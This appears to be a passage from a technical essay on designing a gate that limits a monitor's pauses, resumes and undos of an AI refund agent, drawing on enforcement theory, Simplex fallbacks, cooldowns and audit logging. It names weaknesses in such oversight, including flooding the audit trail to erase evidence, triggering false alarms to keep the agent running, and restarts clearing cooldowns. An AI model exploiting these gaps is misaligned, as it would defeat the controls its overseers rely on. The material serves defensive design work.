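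Edit automata can provably enforce any renewal property if a computer can decide whether a finite run is acceptable and if doing nothing is acceptable. In a renewal property, an endless run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are. All safety properties qualify, and so do some liveness properties, such as the rule that a program must eventually perform an audit if it does anything at all. An edit automaton enforces this rule by holding back all the program's actions until the program attempts the audit. If the program never attempts it, none of its actions take effect and no audit happens.

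Holding steps back works badly for interventions. Ligatti and colleagues note that a mechanism cannot pretend to send an email if the program needs the reply, and cannot safely delay a step whose effect depends on its timing. Most interventions depend on their timing, and an undo that waits 30 seconds for its reminder may reach an agent that has moved on. If the gate falsely reports that the agent is paused, the monitor will misinterpret the refunds that follow. Inserting steps is more promising, since the gate could send the reminder itself, but it would then be starting interventions that no other component checks.

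### Events that the gate can only observe

Schneider noticed that some safety properties are unenforceable too. "Nobody is denied a resource for more than a set number of seconds" is a safety property because it prohibits a definite bad event, but no mechanism can enforce it because the passage of time causes the violation, and no mechanism can stop time.

Basin and colleagues divide events into those an enforcement mechanism can control and those it can only observe. One of their example rules forbids logging in for three units of time after a failure, and another requires a delivery within three units of a request. A mechanism can enforce the first by counting clock ticks and refusing logins until the time is up. It cannot enforce the second, because the violation happens when the clock ticks past the deadline, and the mechanism cannot stop the clock. A cooldown has the same form as the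 login rule, so a gate can enforce it.

By their theorem, a rule is enforceable exactly when three conditions hold. Every violation must become irreparable at an event that the mechanism controls, a computer must be able to decide whether a finite run can still belong to an acceptable one, and the empty run must be acceptable. An algorithm can test this for any rule written as a finite automaton, although the computation required may grow steeply with the automaton's size. For the review rule, the table shows that the only missing transition is under Resume, which the gate controls. The rule "A person must review each pause within ten minutes" would have its missing transition under a clock tick, which the gate does not control.

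Designers can often replace a deadline with a rule that the gate can enforce. Schneider points out that his waiting-time rule becomes enforceable if it counts the program's steps instead of seconds, since a halted program takes no steps. The retailer's gate cannot make a supervisor answer within ten minutes, but it can block every request to resume until a supervisor has done a review, or allow at most five interventions between reviews.

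Refunds are also events that a gate on the monitor can only observe. A gate between the monitor and the agent therefore cannot enforce the safety property "No customer receives more than three refunds a day", though a gate between the agent and the payment system could. Failures raise the same problem. Basin and colleagues consider a rule that after a failure the system must undo its earlier steps in reverse order before it does anything else. A second failure during the undoing breaks this rule, so a mechanism can enforce it only if it can prevent failures.

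### Which rules to give the gate

The gate can stop the monitor from resuming the agent, but it cannot make the monitor propose a pause. If the monitor overlooks a fraud, it won't propose a pause for the gate to check. In Schneider's theory, ruling out more runs never violates a safety property, so no set of safety properties can require the monitor to act. A gate with its own clock could pause the agent after five minutes without a message from the monitor. This would detect a crashed monitor, but not one that keeps sending reminders while the fraud continues.

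The gate also cannot guarantee that the monitor's evidence is true. It can read the three refunds from the payment system instead of relying on the monitor's report of them, and it should do this wherever a second source exists.

Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, offers a rubric for deciding which rules to check while an AI agent is running. A rule suits a runtime check if the harm must be prevented before the agent acts, software can observe the relevant facts in advance, the rule is precise, applying it takes little judgement, mistakes are hard to undo, and the log can show clearly what happened. In Koch's example of a purchasing agent, "Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders" and a requirement for human approval of purchases above €5,000 both score high. A requirement that supplier rankings be fair and contestable scores low, and Koch leaves it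 to design, audits and human review. The rubric is a heuristic that Koch has not tested, and it concerns checks on the agent's own actions.

For a gate on the monitor, it needs one more criterion, namely whether the gate controls the event that would break the rule:

| Rule for the retailer | Crisp and observable? | Can the monitor's gate enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never resume before a person has reviewed the pause | Yes | Yes |
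| Undo only the agent's latest step | Yes | Yes, if the agent takes no step between check and execution |
| A person reviews each pause within ten minutes | Yes | No, it controls neither the clock nor the person |
| At most three refunds per customer per day | Yes | No, this needs a gate on the agent |
| Pause the agent whenever a customer is defrauding it | No | No, it depends on the monitor noticing |
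| Keep interventions in proportion to the problem | No | Only through substitutes, such as a risk ceiling |

Koch's criterion about mistakes also has to cover wrong refusals, because wrongly refusing a pause may be as hard to undo as wrongly permitting an action.

### The gap between check and execution

The condition in the table's second row comes from a problem that security engineers call time of check to time of use. The gate reads the host's state, decides, and sends a command, but the host may change before the command takes effect. A delay between a check and the update it approved contributed to the Amazon Web Services outage in October 2025.

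The size of the problem depends on the delay and on how fast the host changes. Suppose the refund agent takes a step every ten seconds on average, at random moments. The chance that it takes at least one step during a delay of d seconds is then

1 − e^(−d/10).

The chance that the state changes during the check is 2 percent for a fixed rule that takes a fifth of a second, 39 percent for a language-model judge that takes five seconds, and nearly 100 percent for a person who answers within a minute. The gate in the earlier pseudocode therefore reads the state again after an approval.

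Reading the agent's state later shortens the gap between the check and the intervention but does not close it. A conditional command can close it, if the agent platform supports one. The gate sends "undo step 418 if it is still the latest step", and the platform checks the condition and undoes the step in one indivisible operation. Part of the check then happens inside the platform, so by Anderson's reasoning the platform becomes part of the security mechanism. Alternatively, the gate can pause the agent, wait until it has halted, check the latest step, undo it and let the agent continue. This keeps the agent from acting during the check, but a payment already on its way to the bank can still go through.

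A gate can also check possible future states. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a module that approves commands for robots and aircraft. It accepts a plan only if the plan stays safe under every disturbance that its model allows, so ordinary changes after the check don't make the plan unsafe. If the check takes too long, the module abandons it and follows a stored plan that passed an earlier check. The retailer's gate usually refuses when a check runs late, and whether that is acceptable depends on what the agent does next.

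### When refusing is safe

The theorems on enforcement assume that stopping is always acceptable. The empty run has to satisfy the rule, and if a run satisfies a safety property, so does every initial part of it. A gate can therefore refuse all further interventions at any moment without breaking a rule about interventions. But the retailer wants the rules in order to limit its losses, and refusing an intervention can increase those losses.

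*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) draws a distinction that is missing here, between allowed states and safe ones. A state is safe only if the system can stay within the allowed states from then on. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles an hour is still in an allowed state because it has not hit anything, but it is not safe because braking can no longer prevent the crash.

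The retailer can calculate when it is safe to refuse a pause. Suppose the payment system caps each refund at $200 and accepts at most one every 30 seconds, and the retailer cannot accept a loss above $5,000. If the gate refuses a pause because of the 60-second cooldown, up to 90 seconds may pass before the monitor's next permissible proposal. The system can accept at most four refunds in that time, totalling $800. Refusing is therefore safe while the losses so far, including payments in transit, are no more than $4,200. Above that figure, a refusal that follows every rule can still lead to an unacceptable loss. The $4,200 limit also depends on the monitor proposing the pause again, which the gate cannot ensure.

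### A trusted fallback

The Simplex architecture, which comes from control engineering, does not depend on another proposal. A complex, unverified controller normally runs the system, and a simpler controller that engineers trust serves as a fallback. A decision module keeps the complex controller running as long as the fallback could still recover the system, and switches to the fallback before recovery becomes impossible.

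Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft collision-avoidance system that works on the same principle, with a human pilot in place of the complex controller. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

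In the retailer's case, the monitor takes the place of the complex controller, and the fallback is a pause that the gate carries out itself. The decision module has to treat doing nothing as a possible command, so it also checks what would happen if it refused a proposal. It would pause the agent before losses grew too large for a pause to keep them under $5,000, whether or not the monitor had proposed anything.

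The guarantee is as follows. Let A be the set of allowed states, and let R be the recoverable states, from which the fallback keeps the host within A from then on. Let f(x, u, w) be the host's next state, given its present state x, a command u and a disturbance w from a set W of possible disturbances. If the host starts in R, and the module lets a command through only when

f(x, u, w) ∈ R for every w in W,

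and otherwise runs the fallback, then the host never leaves A. The proof is by induction, because each step ends in a recoverable state. The quality of the complex controller plays no part in it.

Mehmood and colleagues prove a version of the guarantee that holds even if the fallback controller is faulty. Their module checks every plan from this controller and keeps the last one that passed. In one case study, neural networks steered 15 aircraft across a circle, and the module kept them at least 1,500 feet apart. Two of the aircraft collided when the networks flew them without the module.

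The guarantee assumes that the model f and the set W cover everything the host can do, that the module reads the true state and decides correctly in time, and that the fallback command works. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee is void when the real system departs significantly from its model.

The set R also has to be about the right size. An estimate that is too large is unsafe, and one that is too small makes the fallback take over needlessly, as Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. They calculated such regions in advance for a path-following wheeled robot and let the module choose among several fallback controllers, with limits on dwell time, the time between switches. The module's decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth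 of the robot's control period. The robot's state is two numbers, its distance from the path and its heading error, and known equations describe how both change.

A host built on a language model rarely has anything comparable. Its state includes the whole conversation, the calls it has started and whatever the customer now intends to do. Nobody has a function f that usefully limits what the model may write next. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, report related difficulties for vehicles and robots that use large models. Formal verification of such models scales badly, and a symbolic description of an open environment is often incomplete. They propose a Simplex layer that falls back to a verified controller. Such a fallback is plausible for a vehicle, which can brake, but harder to imagine for a conversation.

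The refund example has a recoverable set only because the payment system limits the size and frequency of refunds, whatever the agent writes. Without those limits, the retailer would need a model of the agent to bound its refunds. The limits cover only money. If the agent tells one customer another customer's address, that single message does all the harm, and pausing the agent afterward can't undo it. To guarantee that this never happens, the retailer would have to check each message before it goes out or keep the addresses from the agent.

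## What a cooldown can and cannot prevent

A gate can fully enforce a cooldown, but how much the retailer gains from it depends on which interventions share a timer, what starts the timer, and whether the refund agent recovers between interventions.

### The limit on repetition

Under a cooldown of length c, the gate permits an intervention only if at least c seconds have passed since it last permitted one of the same kind. Suppose it permits n of them within a window of T seconds. The n − 1 gaps between them each last at least c seconds and together fit inside the window, so (n − 1)c ≤ T. Since n is a whole number,

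n ≤ 1 + ⌊T/c⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. A 60-second cooldown therefore allows at most two pauses in any 60 seconds, one at each end, and at most 61 in any hour. The limit holds however badly the monitor behaves, and calculating it takes no knowledge of the host.

A cooldown of length c guarantees only that the monitor intervenes at most 1 + T/c times in any window of length T. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2024) proves that, for systems that switch between modes of operation, this limit is equivalent to a minimum gap of c between switches. So if the number of switches stays within the limit in every window, every gap is at least c.

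### Opposite interventions on separate timers

The limit covers one kind of intervention at a time, and the retailer has separate 60-second timers for pause and resume. Suppose the monitor proposes a pause at 15:00:00, a resume at 15:00:30, a pause at 15:01:00, and so on. Each pause comes 60 seconds after the last pause and each resume 60 seconds after the last resume, so the gate permits them all. In an hour it permits about 120 interventions, each reversing the one before, and the agent works in bursts of 30 seconds. This is thrashing, although no proposal breaks a cooldown. (A gate that required strictly more than 60 seconds would permit the same pattern at 31-second intervals, or about 116 reversals an hour.)

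An honest monitor could easily alternate between pausing and resuming, because refunds stop during a pause, which looks like recovery, and start again after the resume. A cooldown is weaker when there are several kinds of intervention and each has its own timer. With k kinds and a cooldown of length c, the monitor can intervene up to k(1 + ⌊T/c⌋) times in a period of length T, and two interventions of different kinds can happen within a second of each other.

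Now suppose pause and resume share one 60-second timer. The gate blocks the resume at 15:00:30. It also blocks the pause at 15:01:00, because the agent is already paused, and allows the resume at 15:01:30. The next pause it allows is at 15:03:00. This pattern produces 40 reversals an hour, and even a monitor that timed its proposals to the second could produce only about 60.

The order of the checks matters here. If the gate permitted the pointless pause at 15:01:00 and restarted the timer, it would refuse the resume 30 seconds later. The same would happen every minute, so the agent would never start again.

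The same choice arises in cloud services that add and remove servers automatically. Rackspace's *Auto Scale Cooldowns Work* describes a cooldown for a whole group of servers, which covers scaling up and down, and separate cooldowns for individual policies.

A shared timer delays pauses as much as resumes, but the retailer would rather delay only the resumes. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot with a one-sided timer. The robot switches to its trusted controller at once but must wait before switching back. AWS's *How step scaling for Application Auto Scaling works* describes a similar rule. If demand rises during the cooldown after a cut in capacity, the service adds capacity immediately and cancels the timer. The table shows how the three arrangements handle the same alternating proposals.

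| Timers | Reversals an hour | Time the agent runs before the next pause |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, 60 seconds each | 120 | 30 seconds |
| One shared, 60 seconds | 40 | 90 seconds |
| Pause at once, resume only 60 seconds after a pause | 60 | 30 seconds |

The one-sided timer allows more reversals than the shared one, but it never makes a pause wait.

### Token buckets, budgets, hysteresis and latches

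A cooldown is the strictest of several related limits. A token bucket holds up to b tokens and gains r tokens a second, and each intervention uses one token. A budget allows at most B interventions in any period of W seconds. A latch allows one intervention and blocks the next until a person resets it.

| Mechanism | Most interventions in any T seconds |
|---|---|
| Cooldown | 1 + ⌊T/c⌋ |
| Token bucket | ⌊b + rT⌋ |
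| Budget | B(1 + ⌊T/W⌋) |
| Latch | 1 + the number of resets |
| Hysteresis | No general limit |

A bucket that holds one token is a cooldown. With three tokens and a new one every three minutes, the monitor could retry a failed pause twice without waiting and would then have to slow down to 20 interventions an hour. Its busiest possible hour would contain 23. (Internet routers have used a related method, route flap damping, in which each change to a route adds to a penalty that shrinks with time.)

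The retailer already limits the monitor to 20 interventions an hour across all kinds, which would cut the alternating pattern short. If the pattern started at 15:00:00, the monitor would reach the limit by 15:09:30. But the twentieth intervention would be a resume, so the agent would then run for about 50 minutes while the gate refused every pause. The retailer should reserve some of the 20 interventions for pauses or not count pauses at all. The limit should also apply to a rolling hour, because a count that restarts on the hour would allow 20 interventions just before 16:00 and 20 more just after.

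Hysteresis depends on the size of a reading instead of the time since the last intervention. AWS recommends an adequate margin between the thresholds for adding and removing capacity to prevent flapping, an endless loop in which each change triggers its opposite. The margin needed depends on how far one intervention moves the reading. Suppose a service adds a copy above 60 percent processor use and removes one below 40 percent. With ten copies at 38 percent, removing one raises the others to about 42 percent, which triggers no further change. With two copies at 38 percent, removing one raises the other to 76 percent, so the service has to add a copy back.

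A controller can check beforehand whether an action would trigger its own reversal. *WVA* (Malvankar, Villard and colleagues, 2026) describes software that adjusts the number of servers running a language model. It removes a server only if the projected spare capacity would stay above the level that triggers an addition, and it changes nothing when measurements are unavailable. The trial compares the complete system with Kubernetes' standard autoscaler, so it doesn't show how much these guards help. The failure rates are also hard to interpret, because the paper reports that the standard autoscaler drops more than 15 requests a second when only five a second arrive.

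In one setting, hysteresis provably limits frequency as well. Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, consider a supervisor that chooses among m controllers by comparing scores based on their recent errors. It switches only when the current controller's score is at least 1 + h times the best one. If noise and disturbances are bounded and one of the candidate models is correct, the average time between switches is at least

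ln(1 + h) / (2λm),

apart from a limited number of early or rapid switches. Here λ sets how quickly old errors lose their weight. With two controllers, a margin of 50 percent and λ = 0.001 per second, the average is at least 101 seconds.

Hysteresis on the refund rate would work poorly for the refund agent. The monitor might pause the agent at three refunds in four minutes and resume it at zero. A paused agent issues no refunds, so the count reaches zero within four minutes whether or not the customer is still trying to defraud the retailer. A decision to resume needs evidence that the pause doesn't produce, such as a staff review.

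The rule "never resume before a person has reviewed the pause" is a latch on resuming. It would stop the alternating pattern after a single pause, but the agent would stay idle until someone reviewed the pause. A latch on pausing would leave the agent running until someone allowed the monitor to pause it again. Both limit repetition equally well, but for the retailer only the latch on resuming is safe when nobody is available to respond.

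### How long a host needs between switches

None of these limits tells the retailer what spacing is long enough. Control theorists have an answer for some systems. Hespanha and Morse start from the fact that a system can become unstable through switching even if it would settle down in every one of its modes. They call the minimum gap between switches the dwell time, and also define a looser condition on the number N of switches in any window of length T:

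N ≤ N₀ + T/τ.

The constant τ is the average dwell time. N₀, the chatter bound, allows some switches in quick succession. The condition has the same form as the limit for a token bucket that holds up to N₀ tokens and gains one every τ seconds.

Take a web service that a monitor switches between two configurations, both with the same normal state. Let V measure how far the service is from that state. Suppose that V shrinks at rate λ while the configuration stays the same, and that a switch can multiply it by at most μ. After N switches in t seconds,

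V(t) ≤ μᴺ e^(−λt) V(0).

Substituting the limit on N gives

V(t) ≤ μ^(N₀) e^((ln μ/τ − λ)t) V(0).

The right-hand side shrinks to zero if τ > ln(μ)/λ. Hespanha and Morse prove that a long enough average spacing exists, and *Linear Programming based Lower Bounds on Average Dwell-Time via Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (Hafstein and Tanwani, 2023) gives this explicit formula for linear systems.

With μ = 4 and λ = 0.02 per second, the threshold is ln(4)/0.02, or about 69 seconds. The next table shows how the upper bound on V changes when switches come at regular intervals.

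| Spacing | Factor per switch | Factor after ten switches |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 2.2 | About 2,600 |
| 60 seconds | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| 90 seconds | 0.66 | 0.016 |

A 90-second spacing is therefore enough, while 30 and 60 seconds don't meet the condition. Even a shared 60-second timer would give no guarantee for this host.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. At 60 seconds the upper bound grows, but V itself may still shrink, because most switches may cause less than a fourfold jump. A better choice of V can also lower the threshold for the same system. Hafstein and Tanwani's method searches for a better V by dividing the space of possible states into small regions, but it needs the equations of every mode.

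Average spacing is also a weaker protection than a cooldown of the same length. Della Rossa and Tanwani give an example with two modes, each stable, in which the system settles if every gap between switches is at least 2.1 time units. If the gaps instead alternate between about 1.1 and 4.7, they average 2.9, but the system's distance from its normal state grows by more than 9 percent in each cycle. The shortest average dwell time they could calculate that guarantees stability for this system was 5.47, or 2.6 times the minimum gap. An engineer who replaces a cooldown with a token bucket at the same long-run rate can therefore destabilise a host that was stable before. Bursts can also raise V by a factor of up to μ^(N₀) before it decays. With μ = 4 and a bucket of three tokens, V could reach 64 times its starting value.

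In *Stability of Feedback Switched Systems with State and Switching Delays*, Vu and Morgansen study controllers that receive the system's state late and also switch late. Their stability guarantee requires upper limits on both delays as well as a minimum average dwell time. This is relevant to any monitor that works from old readings, because a longer cooldown does not make those readings more recent.

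None of this gives a cooldown length for the refund agent. Unanswered messages pile up while the agent is paused, and losses pile up while it runs with a fraudster in the queue, so the problem doesn't shrink in either mode. Nobody has a suitable V for it either. The retailer can still apply the theory by timing how long the agent's work takes to return to normal after a pause and a resume, and treating any shorter cooldown with suspicion.

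### What starts the timer and what resets it

Two gates with the same 60-second cooldown can behave very differently, depending on whether the timer starts when the gate permits an intervention, when the command runs, or when the intervention is complete. If a reminder takes 90 seconds to work, a timer that starts at permission lets the monitor send a second reminder after 60 seconds, before the first has had any effect. A timer that starts at completion delays the second reminder until 150 seconds after the first was permitted.

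Starting the cooldown at permission also weakens the limit on how close together commands can reach the host. If the cooldown is c seconds and a command can take up to d seconds to arrive, two commands may arrive only c − d seconds apart. With a 60-second cooldown, a pause delayed by 50 seconds can reach the agent ten seconds before the next one.

Cloud services tend to start the cooldown only once a scaling change is complete. Alibaba Cloud's *Cooldown period* starts the timer after the last server has joined or left the group. AWS's *Scaling cooldowns for Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling* gives the same rule, with a default cooldown of 300 seconds, but is inconsistent about servers behind a load balancer, which spreads requests among them. In one passage, the cooldown starts after a departing server has finished its open connections; in another, it starts when the server begins to finish them. That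 step lasts 300 seconds by default, so the two start times differ by the length of the default cooldown.

If a cooldown starts only when a command completes, a pause command that hangs never starts it, and the gate may permit another pause every 30 seconds. The gate should refuse repeats while a command is in progress, and stop waiting for the command after a fixed time.

Refused proposals should not restart the cooldown timer. If they did, a monitor that proposed a pause every 30 seconds would get the first one through, and each later proposal would be refused and restart the 60-second cooldown. A customer who could trigger false alarms could use this to keep the agent running. It is harder to decide whether a failed command should start the timer. For a failed pause, starting it would let the agent issue refunds for another minute, which is a bigger problem than letting the monitor send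 commands to a broken platform indefinitely.

If a hundred agents shared one timer, pausing one fraudulent agent would make the monitor wait before pausing a second. Each agent therefore needs its own timer, alongside the cap on how many agents the monitor can pause without approval. An agent must also keep its identity when it restarts, or the restart will clear its cooldown.

Restarting the gate can have the same effect if the timers exist only in its memory. A gate that crashed every 20 seconds would then enforce no cooldown. Smith and Pai's method of counting from the audit trail avoids this problem for budgets, and it also works for cooldowns. Some services reset the cooldown by design. At Alibaba Cloud, when an operator disables a scaling group and enables it again, the first scaling action ignores the cooldown.

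Finally, the limit doesn't cover interventions that are exempt from the cooldown. Under AWS's rules for simple scaling, scheduled changes and the replacement of unhealthy servers go ahead during a cooldown, as do manual changes by default. Alibaba Cloud likewise rejects only requests that its monitoring triggers. Rackspace, however, makes scheduled changes wait too. These exemptions are reasonable, but an engineer working out how often the host may change has to count the exempt changes as well.

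### The cost of delaying a needed repeat

A cooldown delays necessary repeat pauses as well as blocking pointless ones. Suppose the agent issues a refund every 80 seconds when it should be paused, and refunds average $100. Each second of delay then costs $1.25. If a pause becomes necessary at a random moment during a 60-second cooldown, the average delay is 30 seconds, which costs $37.50. If an unnecessary pause costs $5 in lost business, the cooldown pays for itself only if it blocks at least eight unnecessary pauses for every needed one it delays.

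The delay can make some hosts unstable. Hespanha and Morse warn that in nonlinear systems, a compulsory dwell time can keep the wrong controller active while the system's state grows without limit in a finite time. They note that most designs for such systems have therefore used hysteresis instead.

AWS now recommends against simple scaling with cooldowns, and its alternatives suggest two ways to reduce the drawbacks. One is to allow a stronger intervention during the cooldown but apply only the difference from what the host has already received. If the service has just added two units of capacity and a more serious alarm then requires a total of three, it adds one more without waiting. Similarly, if a monitor had paused two of the retailer's agents and then requested a total of three, the third could be paused immediately.

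The other is to leave unsettled readings out of the evidence. AWS's *Set the default instance warmup for an Auto Scaling group* explains how to keep new servers out of the group's average for a set time after they start. The retailer's gate could similarly require every proposal to be based on readings taken after the last intervention took effect. A second reminder based on messages the agent wrote before it saw the first would fail this test, while a pause based on a new refund would pass immediately. This rule excludes the unsettled readings that cause many unnecessary repeats, whereas a cooldown only waits for them to settle.

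The retailer may not need a cooldown on pauses. The gate refuses to pause an agent that is already paused, so the agent must be resumed before it can be paused again. Limiting the monitor's resumes therefore also limits its pauses, except for pauses that follow a restart by staff. The pause refused at 14:00:30 followed such a restart, and the gate would have permitted it without the cooldown.

### Small interventions that add up

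A cooldown limits how often interventions happen, but their total effect can still grow as long as the monitor keeps proposing them. The retailer's gate refuses to undo 20 steps at once, but undo has no cooldown. If the agent is paused and each undone step drops out of its history, the monitor can undo all 20 steps in nine and a half minutes by proposing them one at a time. A 60-second cooldown on undo would stretch this to 19 minutes without changing the result.

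Repeated percentage cuts compound even with a cooldown between them. Suppose a monitor wrongly reads traffic as low and removes a tenth of a service's remaining copies whenever it can, with a five-minute cooldown that starts when each action is permitted. It can act 13 times within an hour, leaving about a quarter of the copies (0.9¹³, ignoring rounding). AWS describes the same behaviour when scaling up, where a group grows again after every cooldown while its alarm persists. The Boeing 737 MAX's automatic trim system, MCAS, also pushed the aircraft's nose down repeatedly, with gaps in between.

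Average dwell time controls the total effect only because the host recovers between switches. Waiting doesn't restore an undone step, so the recovery rate λ is 0, the required spacing ln(μ)/λ is infinite, and no cooldown would be long enough.

To limit the total, the gate has to track it, for example by adding up the steps undone since the last human review and refusing any undo that takes the sum above five. For a service that adds and removes copies, a fixed minimum number of copies also limits the total removed. Malvankar and colleagues' software, for example, requires by default that at least two servers with spare capacity remain before it removes any.

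An intervention such as "set the number of copies to five" is safer to repeat than "add two copies", which adds two more every time it runs. Repeating the "set" command has no further effect, so a monitor that misreads the host ten times in a row does no more damage than one that misreads it once. Not every host may allow this form, but AWS supports both.

Time spent paused is harder to cap. A pause at ten in the evening counts as one intervention but can close the retailer's customer service until morning. The total keeps growing while the agent is paused, so refusing further proposals doesn't limit it. The gate would have to either resume the agent automatically after a set time, possibly during the fraud that the pause was meant to stop, or call a person who can decide.

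## What a bounded audit trail can show

To enforce a cooldown or a budget, a gate needs a record of what it permitted earlier, which it keeps in the audit trail. The trail is also often the only place where the retailer could discover that the gate wrongly refused a pause. Whether a trail of 1,000 entries can serve both purposes depends on what the gate writes in each entry and what it discards when space runs out.

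### What an entry contains

The gate permitted a pause at 14:02:30. A useful trail holds two entries for it:

| Entry | Field | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Entry number and time | 5,204, at 14:02:30 |
| | Proposal identifier | P-1686 |
| | Intervention, target and parameters | Pause refund agent 1 |
| | Evidence and its age | Another refund to the same customer, read two seconds earlier |
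| | Policy version and host state | Version 12; running, latest step 420 |
| | Decision and deciding check | Permit; all passed |
| Outcome | Entry number and time | 5,205, at 14:02:55 |
| | Proposal identifier | P-1686 |
| | Command status | Platform confirmed the pause at 14:02:31 |
| | Measured state and its source | Payment system: no new refunds since the pause, one still in transit |

The gate has to record its decision before it acts, and it can measure the outcome only afterwards. Combining the two in one entry would mean changing that entry later, which a tamper-evident log must not allow. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) describes a broker that controls a coding agent's operations and writes its records in the same order. If the broker cannot write the final record, it reports an audit failure, but the operation has already taken effect. A permitted proposal with no outcome entry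 is therefore a case for staff to investigate.

The identifier shows which outcome belongs to which decision. Without it, an outcome measured after two pauses a few minutes apart could belong to either.

The audit trail also needs to record what happened after a proposal was denied. The gate refused a pause at 14:00:30, and only a count of the refunds in the following minutes can suggest whether the refusal was a mistake. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log an agent's rejected plans along with its parameters and outcomes. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes a design that logs each refusal with the rule the proposal would have broken.

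The retailer should fix the delay before each measurement in advance, because anyone who can choose the time later could pick one that gives a flattering result. Even with a fixed delay, later interventions limit what the measurements can show. The resume at 14:03:00 ended the pause after 30 seconds, so no measurement can show what a longer pause would have achieved.

Missing fields can make a log nearly useless. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study that ran existing agent logs through an automatic rule checker. The logs rarely included approvals and never included times, and the checker flagged 29.3 percent of harmless runs. Shah and Kathrotia also injected faults into 120 agent runs of their own. Logs containing only tool calls identified the step that caused the fault in 16.7 percent of runs, compared with 98.3 percent for their full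 records. Without the fields on authorisation and server state, the full records identified it in only 65 percent. Shah and Kathrotia designed the faults and the records together, so faults in real use would probably be harder to trace.

### Why effects cannot reveal decisions

The retailer already has records of refunds and of the agent's activity, but Fatmi (2026) argues in *Faramesh* that a separate record of decisions is also necessary. Different decisions can produce the same effects, and a denied action produces none, so nobody can work back from effects to decisions.

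The refunds after 14:00:30 look the same on the retailer's payment system whether the gate refused a pause, the monitor never proposed one, or the gate had crashed. A resumed agent also looks the same whether the gate permitted the resume or an employee restarted it.

Faramesh is a gate on an agent's own actions, and Fatmi works for the company that develops it, but the argument doesn't depend on the product. It is stronger for a gate on a monitor, because a refused pause changes nothing that anyone would notice, while a customer whose refund is refused may complain.

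Each Faramesh entry holds a sequence number, a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the proposed action, the policy version, a hash of the system's state, the decision, the time and the hash of the previous entry. Fatmi deliberately leaves out what happened after the decision. Such a log can prove that the gate permitted a pause but not that the agent stopped, so the retailer also needs the outcome entries.

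Recording the inputs to each decision also allows replay. The gate takes an old action A and computes

d′ = Eval(A, P′, S′),

the decision it would have made under a new policy P′ or in a different state S′, without carrying anything out. The retailer could use this to find out which of yesterday's resumes a stricter rule would have refused. Fatmi reports that a stricter policy reversed some earlier permissions, but doesn't say how many.

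Fatmi understates the limits of replay. A hash can confirm that a stored state is the right one but cannot recreate it, so the gate has to keep the original states somewhere. Replay can also test decisions only one at a time, and cannot reconstruct what would have followed from a different decision. If the gate had refused the resume at 14:03:00, the agent would have stayed paused, and the monitor would probably not have proposed a permanent stop 30 seconds later.

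Replay also needs one entry per decision. Fatmi argues that no summary can replace these entries, so a decision can't be replayed once a bounded record has discarded its entry.

### How long 1,000 entries last

A record that holds C entries and receives r entries a second covers the last C/r seconds. For the retailer, that is the 8 hours and 20 minutes given earlier. If outcome entries share the space, that falls to 4 hours and 10 minutes, so we assume they have a separate record.

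Enforcing a 24-hour limit from the audit trail takes 2,880 entries. With only 1,000, a gate that takes its counts from the trail, as Smith and Pai's draft requires, would miss interventions that should still count. Under a limit of three a day, the gate would let the monitor intervene nine times: three just after midnight, three just after 08:20 and three just after 16:40.

A flood of proposals makes this much worse. Ten denied proposals a second overwrite the whole record in 100 seconds. A budget of 20 interventions an hour, counted from that record, would then allow about 20 every 100 seconds, or 720 an hour. Above about 17 proposals a second, the record covers less than a minute, so the 60-second cooldown fails too. A customer who had tricked the monitor into a resume could also erase the evidence in under two minutes, if they could trigger enough false alarms. Shah and Kathrotia list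 flooding among the attacks that their design does not prevent.

The retailer has several possible remedies:

| Remedy | What survives the flood | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate quotas for denials | Entries for permitted interventions | A wrong refusal can still disappear |
| Running counters | The cooldowns and budgets | They hold no evidence about single decisions |
| Pinning entries until their outcome is known | Decisions still awaiting an outcome | Pinned entries can fill the record |
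| Export to outside storage | Everything that was exported | It depends on the connection |

Suppose the retailer reserves 600 places in the audit trail for permitted interventions, 100 for referrals and 300 for denials. If every permitted intervention counts towards the budget of 20 an hour, those 600 places cover at least 30 hours, however many proposals the monitor makes. The flood still replaces all the earlier denials in 30 seconds. Merging identical denials into one entry that records how many there were and when the first and last occurred would help, unless the proposals vary.

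Counters take almost no space. To allow at most B interventions in any period of W seconds, the gate only has to store the times of the last B interventions it permitted, and it refuses a new one if the oldest was less than W seconds ago. The retailer's budget therefore needs 20 stored times, and each cooldown needs one. These times need the same protection from restarts and tampering as any other cooldown timer.

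Pinning works only for outcomes that arrive soon. With a budget of 20 an hour, up to 500 entries could be waiting if outcomes take a day, and the record has room for them. If the retailer waits a week for customers to dispute refunds, up to 3,380 entries could be waiting, more than three times the size of the record. Pins therefore need an expiry time, after which the gate records the outcome as unknown.

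With export, the local record serves as a buffer. If the connection breaks, it can hold new entries for 8 hours and 20 minutes at the normal rate, but for only 100 seconds during the flood.

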